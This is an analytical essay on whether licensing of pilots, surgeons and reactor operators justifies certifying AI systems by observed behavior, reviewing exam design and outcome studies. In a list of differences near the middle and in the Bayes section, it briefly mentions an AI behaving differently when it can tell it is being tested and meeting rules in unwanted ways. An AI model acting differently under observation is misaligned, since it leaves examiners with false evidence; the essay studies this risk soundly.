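# Trusting licensed human professionals without formal definitions as a precedent for AI

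## The argument from licensed professionals

Licensed professionals are people whom a public authority allows to do restricted work after they complete required training and pass exams. The authority can withdraw that permission. Examples include airline pilots, surgeons and nuclear reactor operators. Any of them can kill someone by mistake, and a pilot or reactor operator can kill many people at once. Yet no authority has specified what these professionals must want as precisely as an engineer specifies a machine.

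Some people who work on AI safety see licensed professionals as a precedent for trusting AI systems without an exact definition of alignment. Roughly, they call a system aligned when it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. They argue that if patients can trust a surgeon without a theory of the surgeon's motives, the public can trust an AI system that has passed comparable tests. This would be behavioral certification, in which an authority grants permission to act based on observed performance, without a proof about inner workings or motives. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on how professionals come to be trusted, which is mostly through training, examination, supervision and accountability.

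### How three professions earn trust

In the United States, an airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Eligibility requirements* for that certificate include a knowledge test and a practical test, preceded by a training course for pilots of multiengine airplanes. The FAA also normally requires at least 1,500 hours of experience as a pilot. Once hired, the pilot first carries passengers under a check pilot's supervision and later returns for regular checks. The FAA holds pilots accountable largely through its power to suspend or revoke the certificate. The only part of the eligibility rule that comes close to addressing motives is the requirement of "good moral character", which the rule does not define.

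A state medical board licenses a surgeon to practice medicine, a specialty board certifies the surgeon's training and knowledge, and each hospital decides which operations the surgeon may perform there. Surgeons train in a residency, working in a hospital under senior surgeons, and most of their supervision happens then. For general surgery, the residency lasts five years under the American Osteopathic Association's *Written Exam* requirements. The examination consists of an eight-hour multiple-choice paper and an oral examination of three 30-minute sessions, according to the American Board of Surgery's *Get Certified*. According to an older edition of the American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information*, the board judges education, training and knowledge, but does not decide who may operate. To hold a surgeon accountable, the state board can take away the license, the hospital can withdraw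 the surgeon's privileges, and an injured patient can sue.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* contains nearly all the rules for licensing reactor operators. A trainee may move a plant's controls only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. Before applying, the trainee must perform at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's power or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away), either at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then uses a written examination and an operating test to decide whether the applicant "has learned to operate a facility competently and safely".

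The resulting license has a narrow scope of practice, meaning the acts, settings and degrees of independence that a license covers. It applies to one facility and only to the controls it lists. A power reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under direction before resuming the job. Operators take an operating test every year. The license lasts at most six years, and the NRC weighs past violations and reprimands when an operator applies to renew it. The NRC can modify or revoke the license. The conditions also include medical examinations, drug testing and a duty to report a felony conviction within 30 days. They cover a good deal of the operator's life, but none of them specifies what the operator must want.

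Engineers leave the same gap when they write requirements for systems that combine people and machines. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that designers assume a trained pilot, driver or operator will behave "professionally", and that no system requirement spells this out. By contrast, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that under the aviation software standard DO-178C, inspectors object to any code that doesn't trace to a written requirement and any behavior that has no test. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a study of naval practice, describes clearing the aircraft for flight as an engineering process and qualifying the pilot as "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer comes to rely on the pilot's decisions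 in abnormal conditions.

### What a formal definition looks like

A formal specification states with mathematical precision what a system must do or never do, so that a proof can be checked against it. Cryptography has some of the best examples, because cryptographers define the security of systems such as encryption schemes as a game against an adversary.

1. A referee draws a secret key at random.
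2. The adversary, which may be any program that runs within a set limit of time, asks the referee to encrypt messages of its choice.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick b, either 0 or 1, and returns the encryption of m_b.
4. After further requests, if it wants them, the adversary outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the adversary's advantage, |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|. They call the scheme secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key gets longer. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to convert any efficient adversary with a noticeable advantage into a program that solves a problem experts believe intractable, such as factoring the product of two large primes. If the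 problem is intractable, no such adversary exists.

The bound is strong because it covers every attack that fits the rules of the game, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas testing or simulation, as Fisher and colleagues point out, can never demonstrate that bad behavior is absent. The theorem does not cover attacks outside those rules, such as measuring the chip's power consumption, so the value of a proof is limited by the definition it relies on.

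Nobody has a definition of this kind for good motives, or for an aligned AI system. One obstacle is specifying the winning condition. The referee in the encryption game only has to compare two bits, but motives are harder to determine from a record of behavior. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may be mistaken about the limit, or it may have calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The two cases can look identical to an observer, but a certifier would want to treat them differently.

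If the definition scores outcomes instead of motives, simple conditions can be met in unwanted ways. In another of Fisher and colleagues' examples, an automated air traffic control system could satisfy a rule against conflicts between aircraft by grounding every flight. The regulator can repair the rule by adding a minimum level of traffic. But the rule needs many more such repairs, because people tend not to write down the things a human controller would obviously never do, and it is hard to know when the list is complete.

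*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly treats it as an open research problem to specify behavior in a way that captures what people intend without causing side effects, for one stakeholder and then for several at once. Certifiers also cannot simply convert the rules that already exist. Judging the tools of 2020, Fisher and colleagues called it "a hopeless task" to run the available algorithms on existing standards and expect a complete formal specification. Better translation software would help with the wording, but someone would still have to decide whether the resulting formula matched what the public wanted.

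People also disagree about what the formula should define. *Types and degrees of alignment* criticizes inconsistent use of the term "alignment". *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success without assuming that AI systems share human values. A proof that a system merely stays under control would not establish that it shares its user's values.

### The argument in premises

The appeal to professionals starts from the fact that people trust pilots and surgeons without any such theorem. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

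1. Society accepts grave risks from people whose motives nobody has specified.
2. It accepts those risks on the basis of behavioral evidence and accountability.
3. Examiners can obtain the same evidence about AI systems.
4. Therefore AI needs no formal definition of alignment.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is a roughly accurate description of licensing, but it leaves out what examiners take for granted about candidates. Fisher and colleagues mention common sense and self-preservation, which licensing may never assess in people but certifiers would have to assess in software. The second premise is also only about society's acceptance of the risks. Concluding that the trust is justified requires a further premise that this acceptance is well founded, which is a claim about how licensed people actually perform.

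The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and several authors think something like it is achievable. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, propose licensing military machines for particular missions in particular surroundings. They point out that an ordinary license reflects enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond all doubt. In their scheme, a reconnaissance drone might first be licensed to fly in light winds over flat terrain, then in heavier winds or among obstacles but not both, and only later for general operations, much as a hospital gradually widens what a young surgeon may do. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also takes medicine and aviation as models, and recommends that institutions judge AI agents by "behavioral reliability under uncertainty", with a separate profile of measurements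 for each field of use.

Fisher and colleagues propose taking the license that a human needs for the task, listing what it assesses, and working out how to assess each item in software. This often requires a different test. A written exam works for people partly because their limited memory forces them to reason about the subject, whereas a program might memorize the material without being able to apply it. So "the same evidence" in the third premise cannot just mean the same examination. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, goes further and denies that passing a driving test or a medical examination shows the same thing about a machine as it does about a person.

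The naval study analyzed flight tests of an autonomous aircraft on a task reserved for qualified pilots. The aircraft completed the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot falls back on judgment. This is evidence against the aircraft, but weaker evidence against behavioral certification, because the testing exposed the failure. The third premise is harder to defend when a system passes every test its examiners think of and then fails in a situation they did not foresee.

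Another gap in the argument is that its second premise mentions accountability, while its third mentions only evidence. A regulator can withdraw an AI system from use and a court can order its maker to pay damages, but that does not show that these sanctions have the same effect as a pilot's fear of losing a career. Anyone who defends the argument has to identify a substitute for that fear or explain why AI does not need one.

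### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People tend to use the fourth line to express two different conclusions. The weak one is that justified trust does not always require a crisp definition, and the strong one is that behavioral certification is sufficient for AI. The line as written falls between them. It is stronger than the weak conclusion because it is about AI in particular, but it leaves open the possibility that something other than behavior might take the place of a definition.

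The weak conclusion needs only one example. If people are justified in trusting even one profession without a formal definition of good motives, then trust does not generally require such a definition, whatever turns out to be true of AI. This counts against the view that there can be no grounds for confidence without a proof. It also fits how people recognize failure. Tate and colleagues note that choosing a good path through rough terrain may be difficult, but it is easy to see that a vehicle stuck in the mud has gone wrong. Similarly, an examiner might reliably recognize gross deception without having a definition that settles every borderline case.

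People who favor proofs can reasonably answer that in most engineering, testing is a second check on a design that the engineers already understand. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge before they drive trucks across it. In their view, a proof is valuable mainly as a sign of that understanding, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a large neural network. This is a serious worry about relying on tests, but it does not overturn the weak conclusion, because the worry is about a lack of understanding, and a formal definition of alignment is only one possible sign of understanding.

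The strong conclusion needs a much more demanding version of the third premise. Examiners must be able to collect the same evidence about an AI system, and that evidence must support the same inference from good conduct in the examination to good conduct in the work. Tate and colleagues are sympathetic to licensing, but their scheme requires more than observed performance. It calls for explicit safety requirements, formal methods during development, monitoring while the system runs, and periodic recertification of systems that learn. These requirements concern what the machine does, and none of them defines good motives. One can therefore reject the strong conclusion without holding that AI must wait for a formal definition of alignment.

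Critics of the strong conclusion rely on four differences between an AI system and a human candidate:

1. An AI system's cognition is possibly alien, even if training on human text plausibly gives it many humanlike concepts, as *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests.
2. One certified model can run in many copies at the same time.
3. An AI system may be more capable than the people who examine it.
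4. An AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

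## What professional examinations establish about people

Citing licensed professionals as a precedent assumes that a license is good evidence about its holder. Researchers can check part of this assumption by comparing examination scores with later patient outcomes, or by comparing places that license an occupation with places that don't. The results support the assumption less strongly than the public's trust in professionals might suggest.

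### How test developers build a licensing examination

A licensing examination is used only to decide whether someone may start work, so everyone who passes receives the same license, regardless of score. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes the goal as ensuring at least a minimum level of competence, to protect the public.

Exam developers begin with a job analysis, in which they survey or observe practitioners to find out which tasks the job involves and what a person must know to do each one. The list is too long to test in full, so they draw a sample from it, often giving extra weight to common or dangerous tasks.

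An examination tests only a sample of what a candidate knows, so its result is subject to sampling error, as an opinion poll's is. Suppose a candidate could correctly answer 75 percent of all the questions examiners might fairly ask. On a random sample of 100 of those questions, with a pass mark of 80, this candidate would pass about 15 percent of the time. Given three attempts with fresh questions and no further study, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 39 percent. This is one reason licensing bodies restrict retakes.

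Someone also has to choose the pass mark, or cut score. In the widely used Angoff method, this choice rests on a panel of practitioners' opinions about an imaginary candidate who is only just competent. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. If judge j gives question i the probability p_ij, and there are J judges, the cut score is (1/J) Σ_j Σ_i p_ij, the average number of correct answers that the judges expect from the candidate.

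Margolis and colleagues use a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane to break the inference from a pass to job performance into steps. Examiners infer a score from the candidate's answers, then how the candidate would do on all the questions the examiners could have asked, and finally how the candidate will perform at work. Test developers can support the earlier steps with good marking and good sampling of questions. The last step is a claim about predictive validity, meaning how well a test score forecasts later performance at work, and it needs evidence from outside the examination.

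### The reactor operator's examination

The NRC's examination for reactor operators follows this plan closely. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, examiners take its content partly from each plant's systematic analysis of its operators' duties and partly from documents such as the plant's safety analysis, operating procedures and reports of past events. The written exam draws questions from 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. The exam for senior operators, who direct the others, adds seven more subjects.

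The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) sets the format for a first license and for the shorter examinations that the agency can give to people who already hold one:

| Part | First license | Requalification by the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | 6 hours for an operator, 9 for a senior operator | 3 hours |
| Walk-through | 15 tasks, or 10 for an operator moving up to senior | 5 tasks |
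| Simulator | 2 or 3 scenarios of 1 to 1.5 hours | 2 scenarios of about 1 hour |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires applicants for a reactor operator license to score at least 80 percent on the written exam, and it does not round up. Applicants must also pass every other part of the examination, so a high written score can't make up for poor work at the controls.

In the walk-through, an examiner gives the applicant separate tasks, most in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant. The applicant performs or simulates each task while explaining it aloud. Some tasks have a strict time limit, and some require the applicant to switch to an alternative method from the plant's procedures. Applicants may consult the manuals they would have at work but must know certain things by heart, including the immediate steps in an emergency.

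The simulator scenarios test the applicant as a member of a crew. If a colleague catches the applicant's mistake before it takes effect, the examiner still counts it. If the applicant notices a colleague's mistake and fails to correct it, the examiner may conclude that the applicant agreed with it.

The NRC also does most to justify inferring job performance from examination performance through its simulator requirements, because examiners have to assume less about how skill carries over when the test closely resembles the job. A simulator modeled on a particular plant must respond as that plant would in normal operation and in the accidents it is designed to represent. When trainees use it for the control manipulations they need before applying for a license, its models must match the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The plant's owner has to keep testing the simulator and correct any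 discrepancies.

Nobody has specified an operator's motives, but the examiners try to specify individual acts exactly. The NRC's example of a badly written standard requires the operator to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet this standard. An air traffic system that prevented conflicts by grounding every flight would exploit the same kind of loophole. The examiners close the loophole in the pump standard by adding a lower bound on the pressure, which is feasible for one pump in one scenario.

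An applicant who fails must wait two months before reapplying. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each new application must describe the applicant's additional training. The power company that employs the applicant may write the examination, and may supervise and grade the written part, provided the NRC approves the contents and the final results. This uses people who know the plant, but it also gives a role to an employer that needs qualified staff.

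The NRC requires operators to keep passing tests after they are licensed. Besides the yearly operating test, they take a written examination as part of continuous requalification, which runs in cycles of no more than two years. The standard program lists 27 maneuvers and malfunctions. Operators practice twelve of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the others every two years. Most operators will never face the worst of these outside a simulator. A good record can sometimes replace a test, since the NRC can waive the examination for an applicant who has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant and has worked there competently and safely.

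The NRC is changing parts of this system. The agency's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that general reactor fundamentals are now tested within each plant's own written exam. The NRC can also license operators under new rules for advanced reactors, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, it scheduled a proposed rule for June 2026 that would affect the existing operator regulations.

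### Pilots and surgeons

The airline pilot's practical test is much like the operator's. An examiner watches the candidate fly, often in a simulator, and compares the flying with published tolerances. In a steep turn, for instance, the candidate must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed.

By contrast, the surgeon's written and oral board examinations do not include an operation. The written paper tests knowledge, and in the oral sessions candidates explain how they would manage cases. The senior surgeons who supervised the candidate's residency provide the evidence of how well the candidate operates. The surgeon's examination therefore relies more heavily on inferring what candidates can do from what they know, an inference that researchers have studied most in medicine.

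### Whether scores predict performance

Scores on one medical examination predict scores on the next fairly well. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three stages, called Steps, which doctors must pass to get a license. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* includes a 2008 study by McDonald and colleagues in which USMLE scores explained 17 to 27 percent of the variance in residents' scores on a later knowledge test.

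The link with observed work is weaker. In the same review, Golden and colleagues (2021) found no association between Step 1 or Step 2 scores and supervisors' ratings of first-year residents. *Do the selection criteria of internal medicine residency program predict resident performance?*, a study of one hospital program, reports that Step 2 scores predicted later test results but did not predict residents' performance well. But some of these null results are weak evidence. Rifkin and Rifkin (2005) found a correlation of 0.2 between Step 1 scores and performance with actors playing patients, but they had just 34 residents, too few to rule out a true correlation of nearly 0.5. Supervisors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of how good a doctor is.

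Studies of patients avoid that problem. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini et al., 2014) examined 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure, involving 2,525 doctors who had all trained abroad. After adjusting for severity of illness and other factors, it found that a Step 2 score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 4 percent lower mortality.

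Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, found something similar with a broader group of doctors. They analyzed 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 physicians in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. A composite USMLE score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds of death in the hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99). About 2.7 percent of the patients died, so if the association is causal, the higher score would mean one to two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

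The association between doctors' examination scores and patient outcomes may not be causal. Doctors with high scores may get jobs in better hospitals or see patients who differ in ways that the records don't show, and statistical controls only partly account for these differences. The confidence interval also comes close to including no effect. The researchers worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the examination is valid. They also reused data from an earlier analysis by Norcini and colleagues that had found a 5.5 percent reduction, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation, although the 2014 study used older data.

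Abulela and colleagues also estimated that differences between doctors accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for about 12 percent. A patient who trusts a licensed doctor is therefore also relying on the hospital, and the examination the doctor passed has no bearing on much of what keeps that patient alive.

Examinations can also measure more than knowledge. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a Canadian examination with actors playing patients. Over the doctors' first 2 to 12 years in practice, the authorities upheld 696 complaints against them that warranted further attention. Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had 38 percent more of these complaints, or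 about 1.2 more per 100 doctors each year. The scores are therefore useful for estimating complaint rates in a group of doctors, but poor at predicting which of them will receive a complaint.

The largest differences appear when experts watch the work itself. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates After Bariatric Surgery*, asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. Surgeons rated in the bottom quarter had complications in 14.5 percent of cases, compared with 5.2 percent for those in the top quarter. The study covered only 20 surgeons, who chose their own videos, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold difference.

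This result supports the case for behavioral certification, since a sample of observed performance predicted harm to patients. It also suggests a limit of licensing, because all 20 surgeons were already in practice and still differed greatly in skill after whatever screening they had passed.

People who fail a medical licensing examination do not go on to treat patients, so researchers can compare doctors who passed comfortably with doctors who barely passed, but they cannot see how the rejected candidates would have done. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how many deaths the pass mark itself prevents. Among reactor operators, even license holders are hard to compare, because serious accidents are so rare. Confidence in their examination is based mainly on how closely its tasks resemble the job.

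### Whether licensing improves quality

Economists have asked whether services improve when the law requires a license. The strongest evidence that they can comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) uses the fact that American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimates that licensing reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7 percent. Since the laws could change who practiced and how they trained, the estimate does not isolate the effect of an examination.

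Other studies find that stricter licensing comes with higher prices but no matching benefit. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser dentist licensing. Stricter states had higher prices but no better dental health. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato and colleagues, 2020) studied a large online platform for home services such as plumbing and painting. Where licensing rules were stricter, customers faced less competition and higher prices, but they were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again.

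One would expect higher prices if practitioners use licensing to keep out competitors. Margolis and colleagues trace this criticism back to the medieval guilds. They cite Morath's 2015 estimate that the number of licensed professions had grown to more than 1,100, and describe a Utah case in which a court found that African hair braiding was outside the licensing board's task of protecting the public.

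These findings conflict less than they seem to. The midwifery study compares licensing with no licensing, in work where mistakes killed people and many practitioners had little formal training. The studies of dentists and home services mostly compare stricter rules with looser ones, and tightening existing rules may add little. Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure for a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. For example, a homeowner may be happy with wiring that is dangerous. Still, nobody can assume that a licensing system protects the public without evidence from the occupation in question, and the midwifery study is unusual in providing it.

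Anyone citing the precedent can therefore say that examinations give some information about how people will work, and more when they resemble the work. Nearly all of that information concerns competence. Even the Canadian communication scores measured how well doctors could deal with a patient while an examiner was watching, not whether they would make the effort later. The evidence also comes entirely from people, most of whom had years of professional training before anyone recorded an outcome. Abulela and colleagues' odds ratio describes doctors who went to medical school and then worked in hospitals, so it gives no estimate of how patients would fare with an AI system that got the same USMLE score.

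## The shared human psychology that a pass mark relies on

A driving test usually covers turn signals, parking and ordinary traffic. It doesn't test how the candidate handles a tire blowout or brake failure, though anyone who passes is allowed to drive alone and could face either one. Examiners can leave so much untested because they already know a lot about people. They expect a new driver to have common sense, fear injury, care about pedestrians, and make the kinds of mistakes other new drivers make.

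In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, Koopman (2020), an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, points out that showing a birth certificate is a part of the driving test that few people recognize. It proves that the candidate is human and at least 16. He regards age as a stand-in for abilities the examiner never measures, such as thinking about consequences, slowing down when a situation becomes hard to predict, and doing something reasonable when the unexpected happens. In an earlier post, he considers a 12-year-old who handles a car expertly and knows the traffic rules. No American state he knows of would give this child even a learner's permit, because the authorities don't believe that the untested abilities come with the tested ones.

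Licensing authorities can be wrong to assume that a driver has common sense. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* notes that society presumes common sense in human drivers "rightly or wrongly", and argues that automated vehicles probably should not get the same benefit of the doubt. Even Henry Liu, who favors a driver's test for robot vehicles to keep poor performers off the road, told Fortune (2024) that no test could prevent all crashes by such vehicles.

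*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an evolutionary argument that any complex mental mechanism must be nearly universal in the species. Suppose a mechanism needs six genes working together, and 10 percent of the population carries each one. The chance that a given person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so the complete mechanism appears too rarely for natural selection to favor it. Complex mechanisms can therefore only develop gradually, with each new part building on parts that nearly everyone already has. On this account, people differ in many small ways but share the same basic emotions and ways of planning. They take this so much for granted that they don't check whether a stranger can feel joy, just as they don't check whether a room has oxygen.

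Readers of the post objected that selection can preserve different variants of a gene when the rarer one has an advantage, as with sickle-cell anemia, and that people with similar genes can develop differently in different environments. One reader mentioned that perhaps 2 percent of people cannot recognize faces and hide it well enough that nobody notices. These are good reasons to expect more variety than Yudkowsky allows, but licensing can tolerate a fair amount of variety. Examiners only need most candidates to resemble the people they already know, and long experience with licensed drivers supports that assumption whether or not the evolutionary explanation is right.

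### How much a pass adds to what examiners already believe

Bayes' rule shows how much of the trust in a successful candidate comes from the test. Call a candidate sound if the candidate would work competently and in good faith, including in situations that the test left out. The prior, p, is the probability that the candidate is sound, as judged before the test. Suppose that 95 percent of sound candidates pass and 30 percent of unsound ones do. Then the probability that someone who passed is sound is

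P(sound | pass) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)).

| Prior that the candidate is sound | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 10% | 26% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. With a prior of 99 percent, a group of 10,000 candidates contains 9,900 sound ones, of whom 9,405 pass, and 100 unsound ones, of whom 30 pass. The test cuts the unsound share from 1 percent of candidates to about 0.3 percent of those who pass. That is worth doing, but most of the confidence in those who passed comes from the prior. With a prior of 10 percent, the same test passes 950 sound and 2,700 unsound candidates, so nearly three quarters of the certificates go to unsound candidates.

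If 95% of sound candidates and 30% of unsound ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is sound by about 3.2, whatever the prior odds. If unsound candidates passed as often as sound ones, the multiplier would be 1 and a pass would leave the odds unchanged. This could happen if unsound candidates behaved well only while an examiner was watching, or if the test measured something that both kinds of candidate can do equally well.

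More testing can make up for a low prior. Starting from 10 percent, a candidate who passed seven such tests would also reach 99.7 percent. But this calculation assumes that an unsound candidate has a 70 percent chance of failing each test, regardless of earlier results. A program that has memorized the question bank will probably pass all seven for that reason, so the last six tests add very little evidence.

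Examiners also need experience to estimate the pass rates. They know roughly what mistakes unprepared humans make, and they write questions to catch them. They may not know the prior or the 30 percent for an unfamiliar kind of candidate. Two people can therefore agree on a system's test score and still disagree about whether to license it.

### Sifakis's argument

Sifakis in effect gives current AI systems a very low prior. He writes that when a person passes a driving test, others assume that the person has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, notices what other drivers intend, and can make ethical judgments in unforeseen circumstances. An AI system with the same result has only shown that its outputs resemble a competent driver's under controlled conditions. He likewise expects that an AI agent could pass final medical exams as well as students do, but he would not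 let it practice on that basis, because multiple-choice questions cannot test for empathy, judgment, accountability or the ability to justify a decision.

The argument rests on a distinction between behavioral and cognitive properties. A behavioral property, such as never entering a dangerous state, depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, while a cognitive property depends on how the system reaches its decisions. Sifakis defines dishonesty, a cognitive property, as says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p), meaning that agent x asserts p while knowing that p is false. An observer can check the first condition by listening, but checking the second requires access to what the agent knows. Sifakis thinks engineers might be able to check cognitive properties in an agent that stored its knowledge, goals and norms in a readable form, but current AI systems don't store them that way.

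This supports the claim that a pass doesn't show these traits in a machine. Sifakis also makes a stronger claim, that the AI driver "possesses none of these", which doesn't follow. If observed behavior can't establish that a system has a mental model of the world, a driving test can't establish that it lacks one either. He separately argues that machine learning systems reason poorly and have no conceptual model of the world. That is an empirical claim that may be true of one system and false of another, so researchers would have to investigate each one.

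Examiners can't inspect a human candidate's mental model either. They infer it from how the candidate resembles other people, so Sifakis has identified a missing premise in the case for machines, which someone might be able to supply. Accountability may be an exception. He argues that people can trust one another partly because they can be punished, but nobody can make a machine suffer, and understanding better how it thinks would not change that.

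### Whether the same score means the same thing

Psychologists have a technical name for part of this problem. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if a score means the same thing in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that researchers need to establish this before they compare the groups' scores. In a simple statistical model, the score on question i is

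Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on that trait, τᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is random noise. Strict invariance requires the baselines, the dependence and the amount of noise to be the same in both groups. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the λᵢ to match.

Suppose a person with ability ξ scores an average of 20 + 0.6ξ on an examination. A score of 80 then suggests an ability of 100. If an AI system has seen many of the questions during training, its baseline might be 50 instead of 20, and the same score would suggest an ability of only 50. Both candidates clear a pass mark of 75, but an examiner who uses the human formula for both will greatly overestimate the machine's ability.

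Most of the direct evidence comes from personality and values questionnaires. These often include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, so a person who agrees that they are talkative should disagree that they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) summarizes a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 human questionnaires to 56 language models. Scores on the two kinds of statements correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question, accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variance in people's answers and 81 to 90 percent in the models'.

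Older models had similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites Dorner and colleagues (2023), who found that three models' answers could look consistent by a standard measure without fitting the five-factor structure that psychologists find in human personality. It also cites Gupta and colleagues (2024), who found that paraphrasing the prompt could give the same model a practically opposite personality profile.

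Some results are positive. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to require strict invariance even among humans. *GYROval* notes that the human values index behind its own benchmark fails this requirement across countries. But people don't generally agree with both a statement and its opposite, so the models' failure seems more basic.

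It is less clear how much this matters for licensing, because boards don't use personality questionnaires to license surgeons, and a model that describes itself incoherently might still answer questions about drug doses much as a doctor does. The questionnaire results are a reason for examiners to check invariance on professional exams, but they don't show that it fails there.

### Whether passing a hard task implies passing an easier one

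Examiners can test only a few tasks, so they often choose difficult ones and assume that a successful candidate can manage the easier ones. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardized tests, makes this assumption explicit. In its simplest form, a candidate with ability a succeeds at a task of difficulty d with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

A candidate who succeeds half the time at one level of difficulty will succeed about 88 percent of the time on tasks two units easier. The formula gives each task a single difficulty for all candidates, so it works only if they find roughly the same tasks hard.

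Sifakis considers this ordering part of being a rational agent, and says that AI driving agents lack it, since one may get through a complex intersection and then fail with fewer vehicles around it. As evidence he cites a paper he co-wrote, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), which tested four open-source autopilots in simulated situations where a safe maneuver was only just possible. The tests found accidents, software failures and traffic violations, often because an autopilot overestimated what the vehicle could do as it moved from approaching a hazard to crossing it. These results are a reason to distrust tests that cover only the worst cases, at least for these autopilots, but they are weak evidence about AI in general, which includes systems built in very different ways.

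Two experiments examined whether people assume that a language model that can solve hard problems can also solve easy ones. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people averaged 67 percent, but ChatGPT's success did not correlate with how difficult people found the problems. It did worse than people on some of the problems that people found easy.

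The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict another person's. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. The slope of their predictions against human difficulty was about half as steep for ChatGPT as for a person (−0.32 against −0.65), but the correct slope for ChatGPT was close to zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one. These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they misled participants about ChatGPT.

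More experience did not fully correct the error. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between a human and the AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34 percent of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15 percent when the experimenters presented it as a black box.

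People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that mostly gave good ones. Some parents saw errors a person might make, and others saw stranger but equally useless ones. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of the second. An examiner who reacted the same way could reject a reliable system because its rare mistakes look bizarre.

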